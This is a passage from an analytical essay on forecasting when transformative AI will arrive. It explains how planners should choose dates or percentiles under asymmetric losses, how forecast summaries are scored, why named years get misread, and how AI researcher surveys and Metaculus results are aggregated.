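The year 2030 is the relevant date for one row of the table, and that row's date will become 2031 at the ministry's next review. The derivation gives 2030 no special status. The case for starting early is strongest for the law, even though most of the relevant probability falls after 2030, because a government that misses this chance will wait four years for another.

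The cost used in the rule should depend on what the ministry would do if it didn't start now. If it would start next year anyway, the only cost of starting now is that of doing the same work a year sooner, perhaps £100,000 in interest and upkeep on a £2 million project. With £10 million at stake, a 12.5% chance is worth £1.25 million, well above that cost. If the ministry could never start later, it must weigh the full £2 million, but it can then count every arrival after the start of 2029 for as long as the safeguard remains useful.

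Lead times are uncertain too. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) therefore takes the probability that AI arrives between the finishing dates for an earlier and a later start, and averages it over the possible lengths of the project. Its example is a very long project that would first increase human intelligence and then have the enhanced people work on making AI safe. The essay assumes that the project cannot succeed in its first 20 years, that it then goes through ten stages averaging two years each, and that the chance of catastrophe from AI is 5% a year. On these assumptions, the project has about a 13.5% chance of finishing in time, and starting it a year sooner adds about 0.7 percentage points. That gain is small for most purposes, but not if the loss is as large as the essay supposes.

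Waiting has one advantage that these calculations leave out: next year's forecast may be better. Jewson and colleagues extend the cost-loss model to cover it. Their organiser can cancel cheaply on Thursday, or wait for Friday's forecast and perhaps pay more to cancel then. The average cost of waiting is

*p*′ × *C*₁ + (1 − *p*′) × *p̂* × *L*

where *C*₁ is the price of acting later, *p*′ is the chance that the next forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser act, and *p̂* is the chance of bad weather if it isn't. The organiser should act on Thursday if that is cheaper. In tests on artificial temperature forecasts, this method led to better decisions than three simpler ones.

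In this model, the same probability today can lead to opposite decisions, depending on how much the forecast may change by next year. Suppose the ministry can prepare for £2 million now or £3 million next year, the loss is £10 million, the chance of needing the preparation is 25%, and nothing can arrive before next year's decision. If next year's forecast will be either 70% (with a one-in-four chance) or 10%, waiting costs £1.5 million on average, so the ministry should wait. If it will be either 40% or 20%, with the same odds, waiting costs £2.25 million on average, so the ministry should prepare now.

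The second case looks more realistic for AI. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events happen, when there will be time only for hurried responses. Jewson and colleagues give the example of a council that must decide whether to build a flood defence before it has better projections of sea level. The council may be able to compromise by building a defence that engineers can raise later, though this would probably cost more.

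### Work that pays off late

The probability of arrival by a single early date doesn't help someone decide whether to start a project that takes ten years to pay off. In the lognormal example, the chance that the wait is longer than ten years is 24%. If the project is worthless once the milestone has arrived, its payoff must be more than 4.1 times its cost for it to be worth starting. To match an equally costly project that pays off in one year, its payoff must be about 3.9 times as large.

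The probability before 2030 isn't enough to calculate that 24%, or even to guess it safely, because the two may rise together. The three lognormal forecasts below all have a median at the start of 2032.

| σ | Chance of arrival before 2030 | Chance of a wait longer than ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 8% |
| 1 | 30% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 32% |

In these forecasts, the chance that long projects produce results in time quadruples, even though the early probability rises from 15% to 37%. A funder who saw only that rise might well cancel all long projects.

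Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Under the lognormal example, it would keep only half. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

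In the discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, and thought work aimed at early arrival has more leverage because early arrival is more dangerous and because it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. The commenter added that such work should remain fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early.

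This disagreement is more about the loss function than the forecast, and Gneiting's mathematics can accommodate it. If the stakes depend on when the milestone arrives, the planner should multiply each date's probability by the stakes at that date, rescale the results to total 100%, and take the usual summaries from the new curve. If the stakes are twice as high when AI arrives before 2032, the median moves from January 2032 to August 2030 and the 20th percentile from late February 2029 to October 2028, even though nobody has become more confident that AI will come early. The planner should keep the reweighted dates separate from the forecast, or other people will mistake them for predictions and may weight them again.

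### Sharing a budget

A funder with many projects needs the whole distribution, because each project depends on the probability that the milestone arrives by a different date. For example, three projects might produce results after one, four and ten years, but only if the milestone hasn't arrived by then. If the projects are equally valuable and each doubling of a project's budget adds the same amount to its value, the best share of the funding for each project is proportional to its chance of producing results in time.

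| σ | One-year project | Four-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| 1 | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 32% | 19% |

All three forecasts again have a median at the start of 2032. A funder who treated that date as certain would give the ten-year project nothing and split the money equally between the other two. The probability of arrival before 2030 isn't enough either, because 2030 falls between the dates that matter to these projects.

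The timing of spending raises the same problem. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a philanthropist who wants to make AI safe and can spend money now or invest it for later. Their model includes a full distribution of arrival dates, investment growth, diminishing returns to spending, and a possible late "fire alarm" that reveals the arrival date and prompts the philanthropist to spend all the remaining money. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

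In the results of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the heaviest spending begins after the most likely arrival date. A commenter thought this was odd enough that it might count against the model. It is less odd when the forecast is skewed, with most of the probability after the mode, and when a fund that keeps growing can do more later. But under this schedule there is a real chance that the money will come too late.

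The distribution doesn't have to be precise to be useful, because most of the benefit seems to come from not being certain of the wrong date. A follow-up paper, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), compared a short-timelines forecast with a medium one. A funder who was nearly certain of the medium forecast and then switched to the short one gained 40% by the model's measure of success, and a switch the other way gained 20%. Small changes of opinion made little difference, especially for a funder who initially gave the two forecasts about equal weight.

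### What can be scored afterwards

Planners also need to judge forecasters, and a badly chosen score can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Gneiting showed this with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew how the prices were generated always gave the true mean. A "pessimist" gave the same very low number every day, and an "optimist" gave the same high one. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error and won easily on percentage error, while the optimist won on error relative to the forecast.

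Applied to the lognormal AI forecast, the same four measures would reward four different dates.

| Penalty | Date that minimises the average penalty |
|---|---|
| Squared error in years | late March 2035 (the mean) |
| Error in years | 1 January 2032 (the median) |
| Error as a percentage of the actual wait | early November 2028 |
| Error as a percentage of the forecast wait | early August 2040 |

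Percentage error, which about half the respondents used in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, would push an honest forecaster to a date more than three years before her median. (It coincides with the mode here because the curve is lognormal.)

A summary is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which the forecaster does best on average only by reporting it honestly. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that the forecast's user should choose either the summary or the scoring rule to suit the decision, and that elicitability then gives the forecaster a reason to report truthfully. The median and the other percentiles are elicitable, as is the mean if it exists.

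The probability of arrival before a fixed date is elicitable as well. One suitable scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the milestone arrives by the date and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she states 30% and 0.25 if she states 50%. She also gets her score at the deadline whether or not the milestone has arrived, while the error of a median in years remains unknown until it arrives.

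The mode is the exception because, if the exact date can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, no scoring rule makes the honest mode the best answer for every possible forecast. Heinrich (2014) proved this in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, settling a question Gneiting had left open. That proof relied on curves with a tall spike that contained almost no probability, which a practical forecaster might dismiss. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved the same result for smooth curves with a single peak.

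The newer proof can be illustrated with two forecasters who spread their probability almost evenly from 2028 to 2034, one with a very slight peak near the beginning and the other with a very slight peak near the end. Their modes are nearly six years apart, but their forecasts are almost identical. A scoring rule that made each of them report her own mode would have to distinguish the two forecasts, and the difference between them shrinks as the peaks flatten. By repeating the argument for every interval of dates, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler show that the penalty can't depend on the reported date. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) showed in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that asking for a few other, well-behaved summaries and calculating the mode from them doesn't work either.

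The result doesn't cover a modal *year*, because calendar years are separate outcomes and a simple right-or-wrong score rewards naming the most likely one. That score is fair, but it tests forecasters very weakly. The forecaster in the example would name 2028 and be wrong 87% of the time. A rival who named 2029 would be wrong more often by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small a difference to detect with any realistic number of forecasts.

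### Disputed costs and thin evidence

The best date to have safeguards ready depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. People disagree about that ratio, and few could say whether their own is nearer four to one or nineteen to one. In the example, the best date is January 2032 if being late and being early are equally bad, late February 2029 if being late is four times as bad, May 2028 if it is nine times as bad, and December 2027 if it is nineteen times as bad. If being early and leaving safeguards idle is four times as bad as being late, the best date is August 2038.

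Some disagree about which mistake is worse. In a working paper on when to develop superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and argues that, for the people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who agreed would presumably see the delay caused by any AI safeguard as a serious drawback, while a planner who feared human extinction above all would not. The two could share the same forecast and still choose dates a decade apart.

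High cost ratios also make the plan depend on the early percentiles, which have the least evidence behind them. When a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, only about one in ten should happen, so checking her accuracy takes many comparable forecasts, and each AI milestone happens only once. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that average scores can't assess features of a distribution's extreme tails, such as how quickly the probability declines there. That result doesn't apply to an ordinary 10th or 20th percentile, which can be scored fairly given enough cases.

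Until those cases exist, the early percentiles depend largely on the forecaster's choice of spread. With the median fixed at the start of 2032, the 20th percentile is April 2030 for a σ of 0.5 and the end of May 2028 for a σ of 1.5. A planner who can't choose between the three spreads can average their curves. With equal weights, the 20th percentile is in May 2029, about ten weeks later than with a σ of 1 alone.

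## Experiments and records: what people mean by a best guess

People who ask when AI will match top human experts rarely say what the answer is for. The forecaster therefore has to choose a summary without being given a loss function, and the listener has to guess which summary it is. Psychologists and economists have studied which summaries forecasters report much more than how listeners interpret them.

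### One number from a known spread

People can adapt their estimates to a penalty if someone tells them what it is. Peterson and Miller tested this in *Mode, median, and mean as optimal strategies* (1964). Their participants predicted numbers from a skewed distribution under payoff rules that made the mode, the median or the mean the best answer. They did well when the best answer was the mode or the median. When it was the mean, their answers stayed too close to the median, as if they gave too little weight to the long tail. *Mean, Median and Mode from a Decision Perspective* (Holt and Scariano, 2009) describes a classroom activity on matching estimates to penalties, intended for mathematically mature students.

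In ordinary forecasting, nobody announces a payoff rule. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) studied what professional forecasters do in that situation, using a long-running American survey that asks economists for a single forecast of growth and inflation and for the probability of each range of outcomes. Most of the single forecasts were close to the middle of the forecaster's own distribution. The rest tended to be more optimistic, with higher growth or lower inflation than the distribution implied.

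This is mildly reassuring about professionals, but it doesn't show which summary they use. Economists' distributions for next year's growth are usually narrow and fairly symmetrical, so the mode, median and mean are nearly the same, whereas for AI timelines they can be years apart.

### Students and their deadlines

The best-known evidence on dates comes from students predicting when they would finish their own work. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. They asked each student for the most accurate prediction possible, then for the dates if everything went as well as it could and as badly as it could.

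On average, the students' best guess was that they would finish in 33.9 days, and their worst case was 48.6 days. They actually took 55.5 days, and that average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% finished by their best-guess date and 49% by their worst-case date, so the worst-case date turned out to be roughly the median.

Two further studies used shorter tasks and also asked the students how sure they were of finishing by the date they had given.

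| Task | Average prediction | Average actual time | Finished by the predicted date | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% | not asked |
| Coursework | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37.1% | 74.1% |
| Non-academic tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| Coursework, with students thinking aloud | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 43.6% | 83.5% |

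Taken alone, the thesis result could mean that the students accurately reported the mode, their most likely finishing date. In a lognormal forecast with a σ of 0.5, the chance of finishing by the mode is 31%, and 30% of the students finished by their best guess. Their errors were also skewed towards lateness, as such a forecast would predict. Many finished within five or ten days of their best guess, a few were extremely late, and hardly anyone was much too early.

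The confidence figures count against this reading. A student who knowingly gave the mode of a right-skewed forecast would put the chance of finishing by then below 50%. These students put it at 70% to 84% on average, so by their own account they were giving roughly the 70th to 84th percentile. Judged by how often they finished on time, the dates were somewhere around the 40th percentile, so they weren't medians by either measure.

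In the second study, Buehler and colleagues told some of the students that the purpose was to check their accuracy. These students were just as optimistic as the rest, so the optimism wasn't simply an attempt to impress the researchers.

Thesis students who predicted a later finish generally did finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Asking for the worst case pushed the predicted dates back and removed most of the average optimistic bias, but the typical error stayed at about 23 days.

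### The first story that comes to mind

The third study suggests how the students arrived at their dates. As they thought aloud, 71% of their remarks were about how they planned to do the work, 7% were about past experience, good or bad, and 3% were about what might go wrong. They seem to have imagined one way of finishing and based the date on that.

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tested this more directly in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000). They asked 81 students to describe how they would complete an assignment. A third wrote a best-case story, a third a worst-case story and a third a realistic one. Each student then gave the date implied by the story, and then a date they actually believed.

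| Story | Date implied by the story | Date the student believed | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.4 days before the deadline | 1.5 days before | 0.5 days after |
| Realistic | 1.4 days before | 1.1 days before | 0.3 days before |
| Worst case | 0.7 days after | 1.4 days before | 0.1 days before |

The realistic and best-case dates didn't differ significantly. This doesn't show they were the same, because the averages were nearly a day apart and each group had only about 26 people. Independent raters also judged the realistic stories less optimistic than the best-case ones, though much closer to them than to the worst-case ones. The experiment showed more clearly that students who had just described everything going wrong made much the same final prediction as everyone else. Nobody in the experiment predicted missing the deadline, but 20% missed it.

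In a second experiment, 107 students each wrote three different stories, without being asked for optimistic or pessimistic ones. The first story was the most optimistic, and the students also rated it the most plausible. Their final predictions were close to the first story, averaging 1.8 days before the deadline. The students actually finished an average of 1.0 days before the deadline, almost exactly the average date implied by their third story, which they had rated the least plausible.

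A best guess of this kind resembles a mode because it comes from the single most plausible story. But that story usually leaves out delays that are individually unlikely, and adding up the most likely length of each stage doesn't give the most likely total. The guess can therefore be earlier than the true mode, even while the person making it feels fairly sure of finishing on time.

### How far this applies to AI

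Students control their own essays and want to finish them early, whereas most AI forecasters are predicting other people's work. Observers may have the opposite bias. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when somebody else would finish, they predicted dates that were too late. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people took pessimistic stories into account when predicting for others but ignored them when predicting for themselves. The heads of AI companies are more like the students, since they direct some of the work and have reasons to hope it goes quickly.

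Psychologists call this optimism the planning fallacy, and it is common. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites studies of personal, academic and work-related tasks. People have done similar tasks before, so they could have used their own record. In a fourth study, Buehler and colleagues made students connect past experience to the task, and the optimism disappeared. AI forecasters can't make the same correction, because nobody has a personal record of building AI that matches human experts.

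External deadlines also influence when people finish personal projects. In the second study, 62 students had a deadline for their coursework. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and the students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Their finishing times followed the deadlines much more closely than their predictions did. AI development has no such deadline, and the milestone might never be reached.

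So it would be a mistake to add the thesis students' average overrun, 64%, to an AI forecast. But in AI forecasts too, a person's "best guess" probably needn't correspond to any point on a distribution. Asking for the date and then for the probability of arrival by that date would show whether it does.

### Inflation and railways

Since the 1990s the Bank of England has drawn its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which bands of colour show the spread of possible outcomes. Its central projection is the mode, or most likely path, and it publishes the median and mean in the accompanying data. When the Bank thinks the risks are balanced, all three are the same.

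The Bank of England's use of the mode as its central projection matters when the risks are lopsided. The economist Kenneth Wallis criticised the choice in 1999 because the mode is the best forecast only if all misses are equally bad, whatever their size, which isn't true in monetary policy. In 2023 the Bank's policymakers thought inflation was more likely to overshoot the central projection than to undershoot it. Their mean forecast was therefore higher, and they drew attention to it when they explained their decisions. A reader who looked only at the central projection would have thought the Bank was less worried about inflation than it was.

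Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping the fan charts. He thought they had weak foundations and that the public took little notice of them, and he preferred alternative scenarios. The Bank had published the whole distribution every quarter for more than 25 years, and most people still focused on the central line.

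Large building projects have a worse record with single dates. Buehler and colleagues recall that planners expected to finish the Sydney Opera House in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

Some project planners now base their forecasts on the results of other projects instead of on their own plan. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, describes the method, which builds on the work of Daniel Kahneman. The planner works out the distribution of results for a class of similar past projects, compares the new project with it, and chooses a percentile according to how much risk of an overrun is acceptable. Bent Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance for the British transport ministry applied this method to costs. It advised sponsors of rail projects to add 40% to the estimate if they would accept an even chance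 of overspending, and 57% if they would accept only a one-in-five chance.

These are the 50th and 80th percentiles, and both replace the most likely figure from the project's own plan. The method has to be reversed for AI, because a builder is harmed by finishing late, while a ministry preparing a safeguard is harmed by AI arriving early. The ministry's equally cautious choice is therefore the 20th percentile. In the lognormal example, a planner who adopted "P80" as the prudent standard would choose a date more than nine years too late.

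### "A two-year timeline"

People who discuss AI every day don't agree on what their shorthand means. In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Koby Lewis described having been confused by remarks such as "I have a two-year AGI timeline". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) Lewis first took the two years to be the mean, then realised that the mean doesn't exist if AGI may never arrive.

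That left the median, or the mean assuming AGI arrives. Lewis guessed that most people mean the median, because forecasting sites and surveys that define their figure usually choose it. A reader replied that they usually thought of the mode, and noted that this makes timelines look shorter. Two people are too few to show how common each habit is, but a careful newcomer and a regular reader had used the same phrase for different statistics, and neither would have found out in normal conversation.

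Even several figures may not make clear what a forecaster's best guess is. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *My AI Opinions* (2026) after someone misinterpreted his views. In it, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. For readers who found this too probabilistic, he added that his "modal scenario" had AGI in 2031.

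On Alexander's own numbers, 2031 is very unlikely to be the mode. He was writing in June 2026, so the first 25% of his probability covers at most about a year and a half, or roughly 16 percentage points a year. The next 25% covers the seven years from 2028 to 2034, or less than four points a year. 2031 could be the most likely year only if it held at least half the probability for those seven years. Alexander presumably meant a typical story, one that leads to mass automation in the late 2030s, rather than the peak of his curve. A typical story is a sensible thing to offer, but calling it "modal" is misleading.

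### How likely did Anthropic think early 2027 was?

When a company predicts a date without giving a probability, the missing probability can matter more than the date. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for an AI action plan, Anthropic predicted what it calls powerful AI, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That autumn, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined how likely Anthropic thought this was and found that Anthropic's wording varied.

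| Where | Wording | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blog post about the recommendations | "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | more than 50% |
| The recommendations themselves | it "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027 | perhaps 25% |
| The same document | it "will be built during this Administration" | perhaps 80% by January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | it "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | no clear probability |

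The blog post attributed its "we expect" to Amodei's essay, which contains only a weaker statement. Redwood Research settled on about 50% as a working assumption but put its own probability at around 6%.

The difference between 25% and 50% could decide a policy. A ministry that trusted Anthropic and had a 40% threshold for acting would prepare after reading the blog post but not after reading the recommendations.

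Amodei partly answered the question in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI, within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. He called 2026 or 2027 a hunch too, and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

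These figures suggest that Anthropic's date was closer to a mode than a median. If Amodei's median was two to three years away and his 90th percentile ten years away, a lognormal curve through those points peaks between July 2026 and May 2027, a range that includes "late 2026 or early 2027". The same curves give only a 16% to 34% chance of arrival by the end of April 2027. The calculation depends heavily on numbers from a conversation, and Amodei also mentioned 95% and 99% for the ten-year claim, which would make the peak somewhat later. Still, the result fits his January 2025 statement that such AI was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027.

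His verbal certainty is harder to reconcile with the numbers. Forethought quotes him as saying in February 2025 that powerful AI would "almost certainly" come no later than 2030. The curves fitted to his figures a year later give a probability of 70% to 76% by the end of 2030. Either he had become less sure, or he had used "almost certainly" for a lower probability than the phrase suggests.

Newspaper readers get even less information. A few weeks before the interview, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that powerful AI might arrive "as soon as the next one to two years". "As soon as" marks the early edge of a range, so the phrase is compatible with either a 50% or a 5% chance of arrival within that time.

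### Is a named year heard as a deadline?

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but that most people take it as the moment they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He cites no study, and no study seems to test the claim. The experiments with students can't settle it, because the students gave their own dates rather than interpreting anyone else's.

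If people are 70% to 84% sure of meeting the dates they give for their own work, listeners have good reason to treat such a date almost as a promise. They may then hear an AI forecast the same way, although the forecaster has promised nothing. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by showing people a sentence such as "experts expect AGI in 2030", then asking how likely the experts think AGI is by then and when it would be fair to call them wrong.

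Ord worries that the year will pass uneventfully and the public will dismiss everyone associated with it. He expects some of this in 2027, because many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction when it was meant as an illustration.

If powerful AI doesn't arrive by a forecast date, that should count more against a forecaster who gave it a higher probability. Suppose an observer gives Anthropic's odds for early 2027 and Redwood's 6% an even chance of being right. If the date passes without powerful AI, her trust in Anthropic's odds should fall from 50% to 44% if Anthropic meant a 25% chance, to 35% if it meant 50%, and to 5% if she had read the date as a deadline with a 95% chance of arrival by then.

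To prevent this confusion, Redwood Research proposed in advance that the prediction be treated as clearly wrong if AI obviously lacked the relevant abilities at the start of July 2027, and asked Anthropic to admit the error if that happened. It also warned against concluding too much from one miss, since a well-calibrated forecaster who says 50% will be wrong half the time.

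## Surveys and forecasting platforms: what the published dates report

Survey teams usually publish the year by which their respondents, taken together, give the milestone a 50% chance of happening. That is clearer than a company's "we expect". But the team must combine hundreds of different answers into one year, and the method it uses can move the result by decades.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The fourth survey took place in December 2024 but came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its main results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a separate survey from 2019. The latest expert dates come from the Forecasting Research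 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which a standing panel answered questions in April and May 2026. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later.

*Forecasting AI Progress* gives a figure for 2030 directly. The other values in the last column are either interpolated or bounds derived from other percentiles.

| Source and date of answers | Milestone | Who answered | What they gave | How the source combines answers | Central date | Chance before 2030 |
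|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence | Machine-learning researchers | Years or probabilities | One combined curve | 2060 | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, 738 in the whole survey | Years or probabilities | Average of individual curves | 2060 | just over 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 1,714 AI researchers | Years or probabilities | Average of individual curves | 2047 | about 17% |
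| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 774 AI researchers | Years or probabilities | Average of individual curves | 2116 | under 10% |
| Portfolio, December 2024 | Every task; all occupations | 1,580 AI researchers in the whole survey | Year of 50% chance | No method given | 2042; 2098 | no figure given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Expert panel | Chance before 2100, then dates if it happens | Median of each answer | 2050, if before 2100 | at most about 20% |
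| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | About 1,800 users | A whole curve | One combined curve | August 2028 | over 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | About 1,900 users | A whole curve | One combined curve | October 2032 | under 50% |

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts defines its main milestone, high-level machine intelligence, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. So 2047 is a date for when machines could reach this level under that assumption, and actual use might come later.

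Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two forms that AI Impacts assigned at random. Half estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a clear probability curve in mind would describe the same curve either way.

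In 2023, the half of respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The survey assigned the two forms at random, so a gap this large must come from how the question was asked. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw survey answers from 2023. The median answers also differ by a factor of two at the early end.

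| | Respondents who supplied years | Respondents who supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a 10% chance | 5 years | 10 years |
| Time until a 50% chance | 20 years | 40 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 50% | 30% |

The October 2023 survey is hard to use for planning around the probability before 2030, because whether the typical researcher put it above or below 10% depends on how AI Impacts asked. At least half of the respondents who supplied years gave the milestone a 10% chance or more by late 2028, but at least half of those who supplied probabilities gave it 10% or less by late 2033.

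A ministry that asks experts "How likely is this before 2030?" is using the question form that produces later forecasts, so it should expect a lower probability than if it asked the same experts for dates and read the probability off their curves. The experiment can't show which figure is better. AI Impacts combines both halves of the experiment to arrive at 24 years, or 2047.

The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" matters even more. The 50% date for full automation of all occupations was later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task by 69 years in the 2023 survey and 56 years in the December 2024 survey, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Their occupations question came after several others about particular jobs, including one asking respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated.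 A person who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. The occupations question also left out the assumption that science continues undisturbed.

Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations.

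There are also doubts about the sample. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues checked for signs that unusual people were more likely to answer and found none that would change the results much. For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team samples from. These answers were more than 18 months old when they came out.

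### From thousands of answers to one curve

Each respondent's answers give only three points, so AI Impacts fits a curve to them. It uses the gamma distribution, a right-skewed family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which can't always match all three points. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that bad fits missed the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point. Such errors could distort early probabilities, but the combined result hardly moved when he used more flexible curves that passed through all three points. A gamma curve also always climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a respondent's belief that the milestone may never arrive.

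For each calendar year, AI Impacts then averages all the respondents' probabilities of arrival by that year. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047.

Averaging the years would not give a useful summary, because a handful of respondents entered enormous numbers. Among respondents who supplied years, the mean time until a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years.

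The 50% point of an averaged curve also differs from the median of the respondents' medians. For example, three forecasters might each have a lognormal curve with a σ of 1, with median waits of 3, 10 and 20 years.

| | Median wait | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 3 years | 50% | 89% |
| Second forecaster | 10 years | 11% | 50% |
| Third forecaster | 20 years | 3% | 24% |
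| Average of the three | | 21% | 54% |

The median of the three medians is 10 years. The averaged curve crosses 50% sooner, after 8.7 years, and reaches 54% by year 10, because the first forecaster's high probability of arrival within ten years outweighs the third forecaster's low one. If the third forecaster's median were 60 years instead of 20, his probability of arrival within ten years would drop to 4%, and the averaged curve would cross 50% after 11.2 years. The median of the medians would still be 10 years, because it doesn't depend on how far away the other two are.

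In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve gave an earlier date than the median answer. For respondents who supplied years, the curve crossed 50% after 17 years, while their median answer was 20 years. For those who supplied probabilities, it crossed 50% after 34 years, while the equivalent median was 40 years.

The difference between the average and the median is proportionally larger for the near future. In the example, the average chance within three years is 21%, almost twice the middle forecaster's 11%, and most of that 21% comes from one person. When survey respondents gave the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years, their average answer was 18.3% and their median answer was 10%. A planner who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the average, for the same reason that a planner who can't choose between three spreads should average the curves.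 The median better describes what a typical researcher believes.

Some forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary averages are close, at 5.5% and 5.05%, while the geometric method gives 3.2% and 1.0%. The geometric method fails on the AI Impacts data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can push the combined forecast to the same extreme.

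Adamczewski's own preferred summary pools the answers about tasks and occupations and takes the median instead of the average. The effect is large.

| Combined curve, 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The date with a 20% chance of earlier arrival moves by 17 years, even though the survey answers are the same. A planner who regards being late as four times as bad as being early would plan around this date. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement on the average, and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions, so his dates are better read as a test of how sensitive the early percentiles are to these choices than as a correction.

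He is much more confident that a single year is a bad summary. He recommends saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. For a shorter version, he suggests saying that it is "most likely" to become feasible between those dates. Here "most likely" refers to a range holding 60% of the probability, which readers could confuse with the mode. Giving two dates is better than giving one, but these two would be of little use to a ministry with a decision to make before 2030.

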